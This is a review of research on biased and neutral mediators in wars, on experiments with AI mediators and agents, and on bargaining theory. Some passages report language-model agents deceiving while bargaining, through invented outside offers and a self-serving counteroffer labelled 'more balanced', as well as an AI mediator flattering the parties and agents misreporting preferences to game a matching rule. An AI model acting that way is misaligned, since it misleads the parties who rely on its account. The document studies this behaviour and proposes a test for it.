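If Favretto is right, dividing mediators into biased and neutral hides how success varies with the degree of bias. Suppose that strongly biased powers bring peace in 70 per cent of crises, mildly biased ones in 30 per cent and neutral ones in 50 per cent. A sample with equal numbers of strongly and mildly biased powers would show no difference between bias and neutrality. Bias would look helpful if the strongly biased powers outnumbered the mildly biased ones, and harmful if they were outnumbered.

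In Favretto's account, extreme bias works because it reveals a willingness to use military power, so a state with the same bias but no army would gain nothing from it. Danneman also emphasizes power in *Committing to Bargain*, finding that bargains in civil wars between 1945 and 1999 were more likely when the mediator was able and willing to enforce them. The success of biased states is therefore hard to interpret, because a state that has armed one side has usually shown both the means and the will to intervene.

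A mediator's stake in peace can also matter, separately from whether it takes sides. *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest* (Lee, 2013) studied mediations by states in conflicts between other states and found that neither impartiality nor interest in the dispute explained success by itself, but the two added together did.

### What the mediator knows

In civil wars, rebels often raise their demands to look determined, and governments may hide what they are ready to give up. Wiegand and colleagues argue that a biased mediator is as easy to fool as a neutral one if it knows no more about the parties. They tested the value of a mediator's knowledge using yearly data on pairs of governments and rebel groups in civil wars between 1989 and 2005. The two sides reached a peace agreement in 79 instances.

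A mediator's diplomatic ties to at least one party raised the likelihood of an agreement by 45 per cent, and a colonial tie raised it by 62 per cent. The likelihood was 90 per cent higher for mediators with the most past attempts than for those with the fewest. Having a similar legal system or belonging to the same regional organisation made no clear difference. Wiegand and colleagues suggest that mediators learn more from dealing with the parties directly than from sharing institutions with them.

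The effect of diplomatic ties remained when the analysis accounted for military support and alliances, though the evidence for it became weaker. This result comes closer than any other in these studies to separating the effect of information from that of bias. It does not fully separate information from power, because a state with an embassy usually has aid or trade to offer as well. The result for past attempts may partly reflect the parties' willingness to settle, since a mediator may keep coming back because they are making progress.

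Percentage increases can also sound larger than they are when agreements are rare. For a very violent war over self-determination, with rebels as strong as the government, Wiegand and colleagues estimated the chance of an agreement in a given year at 0.2 per cent without mediation. With a mediator it was 0.06 per cent, presumably because mediators worked in the more intractable wars. It rose to 17 per cent when the mediator had the most diplomatic ties, a colonial tie and the most past attempts. But only six mediators in the data had diplomatic ties to both sides, so the 17 per cent figure applies to a very rare kind of mediator.

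### Teams with a friend on each side

A single mediator cannot easily be a trusted friend of both parties, but a team can include a friend of each. Almost half of mediation efforts in civil wars between 1989 and 2005 involved more than one mediator. In Angola, for instance, the United States, Russia and Portugal worked with the United Nations to broker the Lusaka Protocol.

Teams of mediators complicate the measurement of bias. Svensson counts a mediation as biased if any of the mediators has supported one side. By that rule, a team with one mediator who has supported the government and one who has supported the rebels is biased. If a researcher averages the members' biases instead, the two cancel out and the team looks the same as a pair of neutral mediators. Both methods miss that each side has an ally on the team, which Menninga's measure of balance is meant to capture.

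Menninga argues that a balanced team can reassure and inform both sides. A government that fears the rebels will exploit a deal can rely on its ally on the team, and rebels who fear the government will attack once they disarm can rely on theirs. She found that balance made an agreement more likely, but only when the team was small. Balance also affected whether the agreement halted the violence, though not in the way she had expected. The best team for reaching an agreement may therefore not be the best one for ending the violence.

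When a team of mediators is large, the parties can shop around for the one that offers them the most, and the mediators can send mixed messages or leave the work to one another. In Burundi, many mediators failed to coordinate and gave the parties conflicting signals. In a separate chapter, *Multiparty mediation in civil war*, Menninga found that having more mediators reduced the chance of success, while greater diversity among them increased it. She also found that wars with more battle deaths attracted more mediators, so some of the poor record of large teams may come from mediating deadlier wars.

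### Why raw comparisons mislead

The same difficulty affects every comparison between kinds of mediator, because wars do not get their mediators at random. Similarly, more people die in hospitals than in local clinics because the sickest people go to hospitals.

Suppose 100 disputes are easy to settle and 100 are hard. Biased mediators take 80 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones, and neutral mediators take the rest.

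| | Easy disputes settled | Hard disputes settled | All disputes settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased mediators | 48 of 80 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |
| Neutral mediators | 14 of 20 (70%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

Neutral mediators have a success rate 10 percentage points higher than biased ones in both easy and hard disputes. But their overall rate is 14 points lower, because most of their disputes are hard. If each group had taken on equal numbers of easy and hard disputes, neutral mediators would have settled 50 per cent and biased ones 40 per cent.

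Real mediators may well sort themselves this way. In *Luxory of Choice*, a report on his research into how mediators choose conflicts, Svensson says that governments can pick the easy cases and leave the hardest to the United Nations. Since the United Nations is usually more neutral than a state with allies to protect, this would make neutrality look worse than it is.

The parties also choose their mediator, and Svensson argues that they turn to a biased one when they expect to make large concessions and want their interests protected. That choice could explain some of his own findings about what agreements contain. If a government has already decided to share power when it asks a friendly state to mediate, the agreement will provide for power sharing whether or not the mediator helps.

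Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the mediators most likely to settle a dispute are unlikely to get involved in it. States that favour one side have more reason to volunteer than impartial states, but Beber thinks they are less effective. If so, the record understates what mediators could achieve. His argument depends on the claim that bias reduces effectiveness, which he supports with qualitative evidence. It therefore doesn't refute Svensson's results, but it does mean that nobody can take them at face value.

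Other evidence suggests that choices about mediation depend on the type of conflict. Svensson and Molly Melin found that parties to civil wars accepted mediation only in the most damaging conflicts, but this was not true of wars between states. Bercovitch and Schneider's *Who Mediates?* (2000) found that a mediator's effectiveness did not explain how often the parties to conflicts between 1950 and 1990 chose that mediator. Therefore, no single correction will suit every study.

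### What survives correction

One remedy is to compare disputes that are alike in intensity, length and other observable ways. This leaves out what only the parties and the mediator know, such as whether a deal is already close. Researchers therefore also use models that jointly estimate who mediates and whether the parties settle. For this they want a factor that affects who mediates but does not directly affect whether the parties settle.

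Crescenzi and colleagues tested their idea that the risk of exposure keeps democratic mediators honest. One example of such exposure came in 1852, when the US Senate demanded to see the instructions of R. M. Walsh, an envoy mediating between St Domingo and Haiti, and the *New York Times* published them in full. Walsh was to remain neutral, but the instructions also set out when he should threaten Haiti with a naval blockade.

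The researchers studied disputes over land, sea and rivers in the Western Hemisphere from 1816 to 2001. For each year of each dispute, they listed every state that could have mediated, a total of 168,031 opportunities. States mediated 276 times, producing 133 agreements. The table shows how the chance of a successful mediation changed between the lowest and highest value of each factor, and the results when the researchers also modelled who chose to mediate. The challenger is the state that wants to change the existing situation, and the target is the one that wants to keep it.

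| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator's level of democracy | 155% higher | No clear effect |
| Average level of democracy in the world | 241% higher | No clear effect |
| Treaties and organisations for peaceful settlement that both disputants belong to | 137% higher | No clear effect |
| Mediator's trade with the target | About 2,000% higher | No clear effect |
| Similarity of the mediator's and challenger's alliances | No clear effect | Higher |

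The first column counts every state that stayed out of a dispute as a failure, so much of what looks like greater success is only more frequent mediation. The most democratic states were 111 per cent more likely to mediate than the least democratic and 155 per cent more likely to mediate successfully, which means their success per attempt was only about a fifth higher. After the correction, even that difference is not statistically significant. The United States did about a third of the mediating, and when the researchers left it out, a state's level of democracy no longer had a clear effect even on whether it mediated.

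Crescenzi and colleagues conclude that mediators anticipate which disputes they can settle. Their data offer some support for the idea that the risk of exposure can make an unbiased mediator credible. The world's average level of democracy mattered most for mediators whose alliances differed from the disputants', although this comparison did not include the correction.

To make the correction, Crescenzi and colleagues assume that a mediator's power affects whether it gets involved but not whether it succeeds. If power also helps a mediator secure an agreement, as Favretto's and Danneman's work suggests, the corrected figures may be wrong too. The data Crescenzi and colleagues use also include arbitration and court rulings, so their results are not about mediation alone.

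In the study by Wiegand and colleagues, the effects of knowledge remained after a correction for differences between wars that get a mediator and wars that don't. The correction used cases where governments banned the rebels' political wing. In their data, a ban made mediation more likely but had no visible effect on whether the parties reached an agreement. But the correction does not account for which mediator a war gets, so well-informed states may still have chosen the more promising wars.

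Mediators from inside a society, such as religious leaders, tend to work in less violent conflicts, but Svensson reports that they still made a settlement more likely after he and Mathilda Lindgren accounted for this. They often know both sides and have to go on living among them, so a lie would hurt them more than it would hurt a visiting diplomat. *Dispute or Mediator?* reports that multilateral mediation and decisive strategies, in which the mediator actively directs the talks, also remained more effective after correction. Mediation failed more often when a third party initiated it than when the warring parties proposed it.

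The case for knowledge is somewhat stronger than the case for bias, but neither is secure. Svensson, Menninga, and Wiegand and colleagues all studied civil wars in the 15 or so years after 1989, so their results come from largely the same conflicts and do not independently confirm one another.

### What carries over to an AI mediator

The findings about knowledge carry over best to AI mediators. Lord Carrington, who led the British mediation over Rhodesia, had not been active in the earlier talks, but his side had records of them. An AI mediator could likewise use a complete record of past negotiations between two firms to notice that a supplier who says it "cannot go below 85" said the same thing before each of its last three price cuts. The parties would have to give it those records, and a party that profits from bluffing may refuse.

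Broad training is probably a poor substitute for experience with the particular parties. Training on thousands of contracts gives a language model a general familiarity with how such disputes usually go, much as a state with a similar legal system is familiar with how the other country's courts work. In the study by Wiegand and colleagues, that kind of familiarity made no clear difference, but experience with the particular parties seemed to help.

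The findings about bias apply less well to AI mediators. Svensson thinks biased mediators help in four ways: revealing information, protecting their own side, getting it to accept the deal and guarding against cheating over concessions. A program can do only the first with words alone. A state can do the other three because it can send peacekeepers, withhold arms or promise aid. An AI mediator that a company trained to favour one laboratory would have a state's bias without its power, so there is little reason to expect the same result.

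An AI mediator could have another kind of power. Two laboratories could let it control access to part of their computing hardware, so that it could act against a breach. Or a government could back it and penalise a laboratory that broke the agreement. The laboratories would then also have to consider the government's bias, since it might favour domestic companies over foreign ones.

A balanced team is easier to reproduce with AI mediators. Each laboratory could bring one that it trusts, and the two systems could work on a joint proposal. Menninga's results give some reason to keep such a team small. They give less reason to expect the agreement to hold, because an AI mediator can only report the other side's cheating, not punish it as an allied state could.

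Neutrality may also be hard to recognise when the parties are unequal. Norway helped the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka build up the organisation they needed to take part in peace talks, and the Sinhalese majority came to see Norway as biased towards the rebels. An AI mediator that explained a complicated contract to a small supplier would face the same complaint from a large buyer with its own lawyers. If it explained nothing, the supplier could complain that it favoured the buyer.

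Selection will affect the record of AI mediators as much as it affects that of states. Companies are likely to try them first on small, routine disputes, and a high rate of agreement there will be weak evidence of how they would do between two laboratories racing to build the most capable model. But researchers studying purchasing disputes, unlike those studying wars, could assign mediators at random. Svensson and Karen Brounéus did something similar in a trial of a dialogue programme in Ethiopia, choosing by lot which of the interested people took part. A company with thousands of suppliers could assign its disputes at random to a neutral AI mediator, a biased one or none, and see which deals the parties sign and which they keep.

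## Experiments with AI agents and AI mediators

Researchers have compared how AI systems perform with and without a mediator, mostly in games and role-plays. In some of these experiments, AI agents decide whether to delegate to a mediator, and ordinary software carries out the mediator's rule. This setup tests whether AI agents can make good use of a mediator. Testing whether an AI mediator deserves trust requires an AI system in that role, because ordinary software cannot break its rule or slant what it says.

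### Language models that write the mediator's rule

Tewolde and colleagues were the first to let language models delegate to a mediator. Their set of tests, CoopEval, used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The researchers prompted every model to maximise its own points and replaced the usual names of games and moves with neutral tags, so that a model could not simply recall the textbook answer.

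The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and the seller with the lower price gains at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides whether to share the proceeds. The public goods game works like the three firms' shared safety project, except that each contribution of 1 gives each player only 0.5.

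Before playing, each model proposed a rule for how the mediator would act, depending on how many players delegated. The models then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes took effect. Each model then chose whether to delegate to the mediator or play for itself. Without the vote, models that all wanted a mediator might have delegated to different ones.

The researchers compared mediation with other devices, including contracts, under which players agree to pay each other depending on what they do, and repeated play against the same opponent. The six models made more than 50,000 decisions in all. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

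| | No device | Repeated play | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In theory, all these devices can support full cooperation. The shortfall under mediation came largely from two models. GPT-4o averaged 0.24 with a mediator and Qwen3-30B averaged 0.58, while the other four averaged between 0.76 and 0.87. These two models often did not delegate even when the winning rule made it worthwhile. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its dominant choice but still picked its move at random to "stay unpredictable", even though this could only lose it points when a mediator was offering to protect it.

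One unreliable player does more damage in a larger group. In the public goods game, if two players contribute and the third does not, the contributors end up with 1 each, the same as if they had kept their money, so a mediator cannot help two players if the third stays out. If every combination of models is equally likely, 44 per cent of pairs but only 30 per cent of trios contain neither GPT-4o nor Qwen3-30B, which probably explains part of the low score.

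Some of the proposed rules were also faulty. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, between 80 and 89 per cent of proposals made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22 per cent lower in the other two games, mostly because of proposals from GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and, in the public goods game, GPT-5.2. Voting eliminated many of the faulty rules, and one good proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate.

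Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to whichever models earned the most. Without any device, the average payoff fell to 0.02. With mediation it rose to 1.00, because the models that failed to delegate earned less and almost disappeared. The models didn't learn, so the result shows that a mediator works well among agents that can follow its logic, and that agents that can't will lose users. Contracts also reached 1.00 and repeated play reached 0.99, so parties that expect to keep dealing with each other may not need a third party.

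The models mostly explained delegating by citing their own payoff or what a rational opponent would do, and rarely appealed to the common good. This is encouraging for mediation between rivals, since mediation does not depend on the agents being kind. In an assurance game where full cooperation pays 5, mediation also raised the average payoff from 3.7 to 4.7. Without mediation, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 had often missed the better equilibrium.

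### Training the mediator itself

In CoopEval, the mediator's rule was fixed before any agent delegated to it. Ivanov and colleagues had earlier trained a mediator by trial and error alongside the agents it was meant to serve. Those agents were small neural networks that learned only from their own rewards and could try delegating as one of their moves.

The mediator's objective was to maximize the total payoff of the agents that had delegated to it. The researchers then added two constraints. An agent that delegates must do at least as well, on average, as it would have by staying out, and an agent that stays out must do no better than it would have by delegating. During training, the program gave extra weight to the payoff of any delegating agent that was doing worse than it would by staying out, and negative weight to the payoff of any agent that stayed out and was doing better than it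 would by delegating. These weights grew in size while a constraint was being broken and shrank once it was met by a margin.

The constraints were unnecessary in the prisoner's dilemma. Without a mediator, the agents cooperated less than 1 per cent of the time. With a mediator trained only to maximise the total, they delegated about 96 per cent of the time. The mediator almost always cooperated for both agents when both had delegated, and almost never cooperated when only one had. It had learned the rule that makes delegating weakly dominant. With only two parties, a mediator acting for one has no reason to help the other, and when it acts for both, nobody is left outside to exploit them.

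With three parties, one can profit by staying out, as in the earlier example of the Pareto mediator. In the researchers' version of the public goods game, each contribution of 1 yields 2/3 to every player. If the mediator contributes for two of the three agents, each of them gains 1/3, while the third gains 4/3 by keeping its money. The third agent would gain only 1 if it joined.

The best rule under the constraints is to contribute for a pair only 75 per cent of the time. The outsider's expected gain then falls to 1, so it does no worse by joining, while the pair still gains 0.25 each. The mediator learned to contribute 77 per cent of the time, which left the outsider with a gain of about 1.03 and therefore a slight reason not to delegate.

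The next table shows average payoffs in games with different numbers of agents, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents | No mediator | Mediator maximising the total | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

In a repeated version with three agents, the unconstrained mediator reached 0.15 and the constrained one reached 0.48 when agents could withdraw at every step. When delegation lasted ten steps, the two mediators reached 0.96 and 0.99 respectively. Binding the agents for longer made more difference than adding the constraints.

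Ivanov and colleagues chose games whose best outcome they already knew, so the results provide little evidence about disputes where even the mediator is unsure what a good outcome would be. The agents also had many rounds to learn how the mediator behaved, and their mistakes had no serious consequences. The 77 per cent figure also shows that a trained mediator may satisfy its constraints only approximately.

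### Language models that propose and persuade

A language model can mediate in ordinary language, so it can take on disputes that can't be written as a table of payoffs. It also has to decide for itself what to propose. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a mediator needs to know to do this well.

In one market of the kind used in the experiments, agent A starts with three units of X and one of Y, and agent B with one of X and three of Y. A values each X at 5 and each Y at 95, while B values each X at 55 and each Y at 45. If they swap three X for three Y, A gains 270 and B gains 30. B would rather insist on three X for one Y, which would bring B 120 and A only 80, and reduce the total gain from 300 to 200.

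When two copies of a model negotiated such trades directly, telling them each other's exact values could do harm. In markets where B had more scope for hard bargaining, GPT-6 Sol agents made more hard-bargaining demands when they knew these values than when they knew only which good the other preferred. B's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum total, but A's fell by more than 22 points.

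In another arrangement, a third copy of the model acted as mediator and was told to maximise the total gain. It proposed a trade, which each agent privately accepted or rejected. The researchers compared the two arrangements for four models in 30 markets. Mediators that knew the exact values came close to the maximum total gain, while direct talks worked better when the agents knew only each other's rankings. Mediators that knew only the rankings, or less, did worse than direct talks, because agents who talk can learn from each other's offers. Erdogan and colleagues point out that the two arrangements also differ in their instructions and in who makes the proposals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of information.

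The experimenters gave these mediators the parties' true values. Real parties would have to report their own values, and the rule gives them a reason to lie. If B claimed that each Y was worth 60 to it, the mediator would expect B to refuse the full swap and would propose three X for two Y instead. B's true gain would rise from 30 to 75.

*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh et al., 2025) tested mediators in longer conversations with more than two parties. Its six cases, including one in which a drug company and a health insurer negotiate a contract, came from teaching materials by Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties, each with its own ranking of the options on every topic. The researchers told some groups to compete, some to avoid contentious topics and some to accommodate one another, and gave others no style.

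The mediator watched the conversation and decided when to speak. A generic version used two simple prompts. A "socially intelligent" version looked for misunderstandings, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and failures of communication, then drafted three possible interventions and chose the best. GPT-4.1 measured agreement by recording each party's position on each topic from what the party said, then scoring how close each pair of parties was. The table shows how many percentage points consensus rose between the first ten and last ten turns when GPT-4.1 was also the mediator.

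| Parties' style | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| None assigned | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The more sophisticated mediator helped most when the parties were competing, the most important case for rivals. But both mediators did worse than no mediator when the parties preferred to start with the easy topics. Averaged over the four styles, the sophisticated mediator improved on what the parties achieved alone by less than one percentage point, and the generic one did about half a point worse. Each figure comes from only 30 conversations, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

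GPT-4.1 also graded the skill of each intervention, but its grades had almost no correlation with whether consensus then improved. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because stubborn parties reject good advice and a good mediator sometimes has to bring disagreements into the open. The grades may also be unreliable, since models might favour their own output. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 gave its own interventions 4.8 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for o4-mini and 3.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, although o4-mini produced the largest rise in consensus.

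Simulated parties may also be easier or harder to influence than real ones. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o played the buyer, who wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Some sellers had no mediator, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had an AI mediator. A small version of GPT-5 decided after each message whether the AI mediator should step in, and the full version wrote what it said.

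| | No mediator | Human mediator | AI mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 59 | 50 | 55 |
| Ended without agreement | 54% | 58% | 47% |

The differences in this table are not statistically significant. But the share of negative emotion in sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's interventions to 0.18 after them, while human mediators produced no clear change. The AI mediator also suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, so that trade-offs could benefit both, its disputes appeared to end with higher joint gains than those with human mediators, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The human mediators were novices, so the experiment doesn't show how the AI would compare with professionals.

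### Whether AI mediators favour a side

Most of these measures would not detect favouritism. Consensus in ProMediate rises by the same amount whether two parties meet in the middle or one persuades the other to concede everything. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 972 real mediation cases and tracks how each party's attitude moves towards settlement. But it averages this movement over the parties, so the score is the same whether each party moves one step or one moves two and the other none.

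A mediator can score perfectly on a measure and still divide the gains unequally. In the market with X and Y, a mediator that maximises the total gain must propose the full swap, which gives A nine times as much as B. B accepts because the only alternative is no trade, but it might have got more by bargaining directly. Such a mediator's proposals favour whichever party values the traded goods more strongly, so a party that knew it valued them less would have good reason to choose a different mediator.

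Hale and Gratch scored the two sides separately. In disputes with room for trade-offs, the AI mediator's advantage over human mediators was statistically significant for sellers but not for buyers. The two estimated effects were similar in size, so the difference in significance is not good evidence of a bias towards sellers.

The clearest measurement of uneven treatment comes from a system that mediates between opinions rather than bargaining positions. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024, writes statements that a divided group might endorse. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), it found common ground better than human mediators did and left groups less divided. Its first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the statements it revised after participants' critiques tended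 to give the minority too much weight. That may be a reasonable way to get everyone's consent, but if a mediator between firms or laboratories gave ground to whoever objected, the parties would learn to object.

A mediator can also lean towards whichever party it is talking to. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared an AI mediator based on GPT-4o with professional mediators in private conversations that prepared people for a dispute between flatmates. The AI was better at working out what people wanted, with an average error about a third smaller. But 37 per cent of its messages affirmed what the person had said, compared with 19 per cent for the professionals. After talking to the AI, people rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who talked to a professional rated them as less important.

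If such a mediator met both sides, each might become more convinced that it was right. The study is weak evidence of this effect because it had just 38 participants. Revising the instructions was enough to reduce the rate of flattery to 17 per cent. Participants' trust in the AI rose about as much as their trust in the professionals, so a party's impression of a mediator is a poor guide to whether the mediator is serving it well.

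A model's own opinions are another possible source of bias. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested four language models on questions with no settled answer and found that models acting as judges or debaters leaned strongly towards the position they already preferred. A mediator's role differs from a judge's, but it also involves deciding whose demand is unreasonable, and this tendency could affect that decision. The bias would probably matter more in a dispute over whether a new model is too dangerous to train than in one over the price of a shipment.

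### Whether they misstate a party's position

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model will misrepresent one party's position to the other in order to secure a deal. Liu and colleagues measured consensus, and Hale and Gratch measured emotion and points. Neither study compared the mediator's statements about a party with the information it had about that party.

The nearest evidence concerns language models that bargain for themselves. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training models to get better bargains made them deceptive in several different training set-ups. Models can also deceive without such training. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some invented outside offers to strengthen their bargaining position. The model that did this most often, o4-mini, was also the one that raised consensus most in ProMediate's comparison. In the experiments by Erdogan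 and colleagues, a GPT-5.1 agent described a counteroffer as "more balanced" when it raised the agent's own share of the gains from 27 to 93 per cent.

A mediator has no such stake in the price, so these results may not carry over. But it may have a stake in reaching agreement, like the procurement mediator described earlier. In the jersey dispute, the AI mediator was instructed to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement, and the human mediators earned a bonus only if the parties settled. If a model can learn to deceive from being rewarded for a good price, it might also learn to deceive from being rewarded for a signed contract.

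Mediators in the experiments so far have also had little opportunity to lie unnoticed. In the jersey dispute and in ProMediate, the mediator spoke in front of everyone, so a party could correct any false account of its position. The mediator that Bergen and Kraus tested spoke to people in private but knew nothing about the other side's preferences, so it had nothing to misreport. The risk is greatest when a mediator knows both sides' positions and meets each side privately.

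This would be inexpensive to test. A researcher could give a model both firms' true figures from the shipment example, have it talk to each agent separately, and count how often it misstates either figure. The instructions could stress reaching a deal for half the mediators and accuracy for the other half. Because the researcher would know both true figures, they could check the mediator's statements without having to judge what counts as fair.

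## How the parties can manipulate a mediator

The parties can deceive even an honest mediator, most simply by giving it false figures. Some rules that look fair reward them for doing so.

### Splitting the difference

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) studied a natural rule for a mediator between a buyer and a seller. Each side submits a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise they don't trade.

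Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each side knows only its own figure. If both submitted their true figures, they would trade whenever the value exceeded the cost. Their total gain would average 1/6, counting no deal as zero.

But the parties can expect to gain more by lying. If a seller with a cost of 0.6 faces an honest buyer, it expects to gain 0.04 by asking for 0.6. If it asks for 0.73, it loses some sales but gets a better price on the rest, and its expected gain rises to 0.053. The buyer has the same reason to understate its value.

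In the equilibrium where prices rise linearly with the seller's true cost and the buyer's true value, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. A seller with a cost of 0.6 asks for 0.65. A buyer with a value of 1 offers 0.75, and they trade at 0.70. A buyer with a value of 0.8 offers only 0.62, so they don't trade, even though trading would have created a gain of 0.2.

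The buyer's offer reaches the seller's price only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. A positive gap of size d has probability density 1 − d, so the average total gain is the integral of d(1 − d) over the gaps at which the parties trade. This is 1/6 if they trade at every positive gap and 9/64 if they trade only at gaps of 1/4 or more. False reports prevent 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals but eliminate only 16 per cent of the gains, because the lost deals are the least valuable.

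The mediator could get honest reports by switching to an incentive-compatible rule, which would arrange a deal only if the reported gap was at least 1/4 and set the price at (c + v + 1/2)/3. The total gain would still be 9/64, and the mediator would have to let a deal fail when it knew that the gap was, say, 0.2. It would need to be committed to its rule, like the mediator that sometimes walks out on two strong parties.

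### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can achieve more than 9/64 in this example. Their general theorem says that no procedure has an equilibrium in which trade happens exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, if the following conditions hold:

- One seller has one item to offer to one buyer, and each knows only its own valuation.
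- The valuations are independent, each can fall anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Each party cares only about its expected gain, and values money separately from the item.
- Each party takes part only if it does not expect to lose by doing so.
- Nobody else adds money to the deal.

The second condition excludes some easy cases. If the seller's cost is always below 0.5 and the buyer's value is always above it, a fixed price of 0.5 captures every gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example in which the cost is either 1 or 4 and the value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 also captures every gain there, because no valuation falls between 1 and 3.

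To see why the theorem holds, suppose a mediator must let every worthwhile deal go ahead. It can get both sides to report honestly if each party's report affects whether there is a deal but never the price that party pays or receives. The buyer then pays the seller's cost, which is the lowest value the buyer could have reported and still got the item. The seller receives the buyer's value, which is the highest cost the seller could have reported and still made the sale. If the cost is 0.6 and the value is 1, the buyer pays 0.6 and the seller receives 1, so somebody else has to provide the remaining 0.4.

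The shortfall always equals the whole gain from the deal, which averages 1/6 in the example. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy would be enough. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains that the mediator has to reward each party for the information it reveals.

A more intelligent mediator faces the same limit because, by the revelation principle, the theorem covers every procedure it could use. More computation does not remove the parties' reasons to lie. If a mediator got better at guessing a seller's cost from its choice of words, the seller would choose words that suggested a higher cost. A mediator that knows only the possible ranges and what the parties tell it can do no better than a procedure in which each party submits a sealed bid.

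Intelligence can help when bargaining falls short of the theoretical limit, and a good mediator might save some of the deals that poor bargaining loses. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* analysed about 265,000 negotiations over used cars. In more than half of those that failed, a deal would have benefited both sides, and the failures wasted 12 to 23 per cent of the available gains. Private information explained only part of the loss. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, and the weaker ones did well only when a wide range of prices was acceptable to both sides.

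### What can relax the limit

One remedy is a subsidy from an outsider. In the example, the subsidy would have to be as large as the total gains from trade, so it makes sense only for someone who benefits from the deal without being a party to it. A government that wanted two laboratories to slow down, for instance, might be willing to pay it.

A mediator that tries to make money reduces the total gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated that a broker that controlled all trade between the two sides would earn the most by arranging deals only when the gap was at least 1/2. That would cut the total gain to 1/12, and the broker would keep half of it.

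A mediator can also use information that does not come from the parties. If public prices for raw materials show that the seller's cost is below 0.5, and the buyer's own sales show that its value is above 0.5, a fixed price of 0.5 will always benefit both. An AI system's intelligence would help here, because it could be very good at finding and combining such evidence. But the evidence must come from sources that the parties cannot easily distort.

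Evidence from the parties also works if the mediator can verify it. A seller with high costs has reason to prove them, so a mediator can assume that a seller who shows no invoices has low costs. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* gives a patient's blood type and facts that a firm can be legally punished for misstating as examples of information a mediator might be able to verify. A laboratory's computing records might also qualify if the laboratory couldn't alter them.

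Without any of these, a mediator can still remove the incentive to lie by announcing a price in advance and asking each side only whether it accepts. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price can secure at least half of the possible gains when the median cost is below the median value. In the running example, the two medians are equal, and a fixed price of 0.5 loses a quarter of the possible gains.

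| Arrangement | When the parties trade | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides' figures are known | Value exceeds cost | 0.167 |
| Splitting the difference | Value exceeds cost by at least 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Fixed price of 0.5 | Cost is below 0.5 and value is above it | 0.125 |
| Broker maximising its own profit | Value exceeds cost by at least 0.5 | 0.083 |

The fixed price gives up a little of what sealed offers achieve, but neither side needs to guess how much the other is exaggerating.

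AI agents seem to notice when a rule rewards lying. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had language models rank the partners they wanted under several matching rules. One was the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to first choices, so an agent can do better by ranking a safe option above its real favorite. The agents that misreported their preferences under this rule got better partners than they would have if everyone had been honest. The agents knew a lot about one another's preferences, and agents with less information might find it harder to benefit from lying.

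### Making each report matter less

When there are many parties, a mediator that gives private advice can also limit manipulation by ensuring that one party's report hardly changes the advice others receive, an approach that *Robust Mediators in Large Games* develops. For example, a driver might lie about a destination to a route-suggestion app so that it sends other cars elsewhere. The lie achieves little if it hardly changes the routes the app suggests to other drivers.

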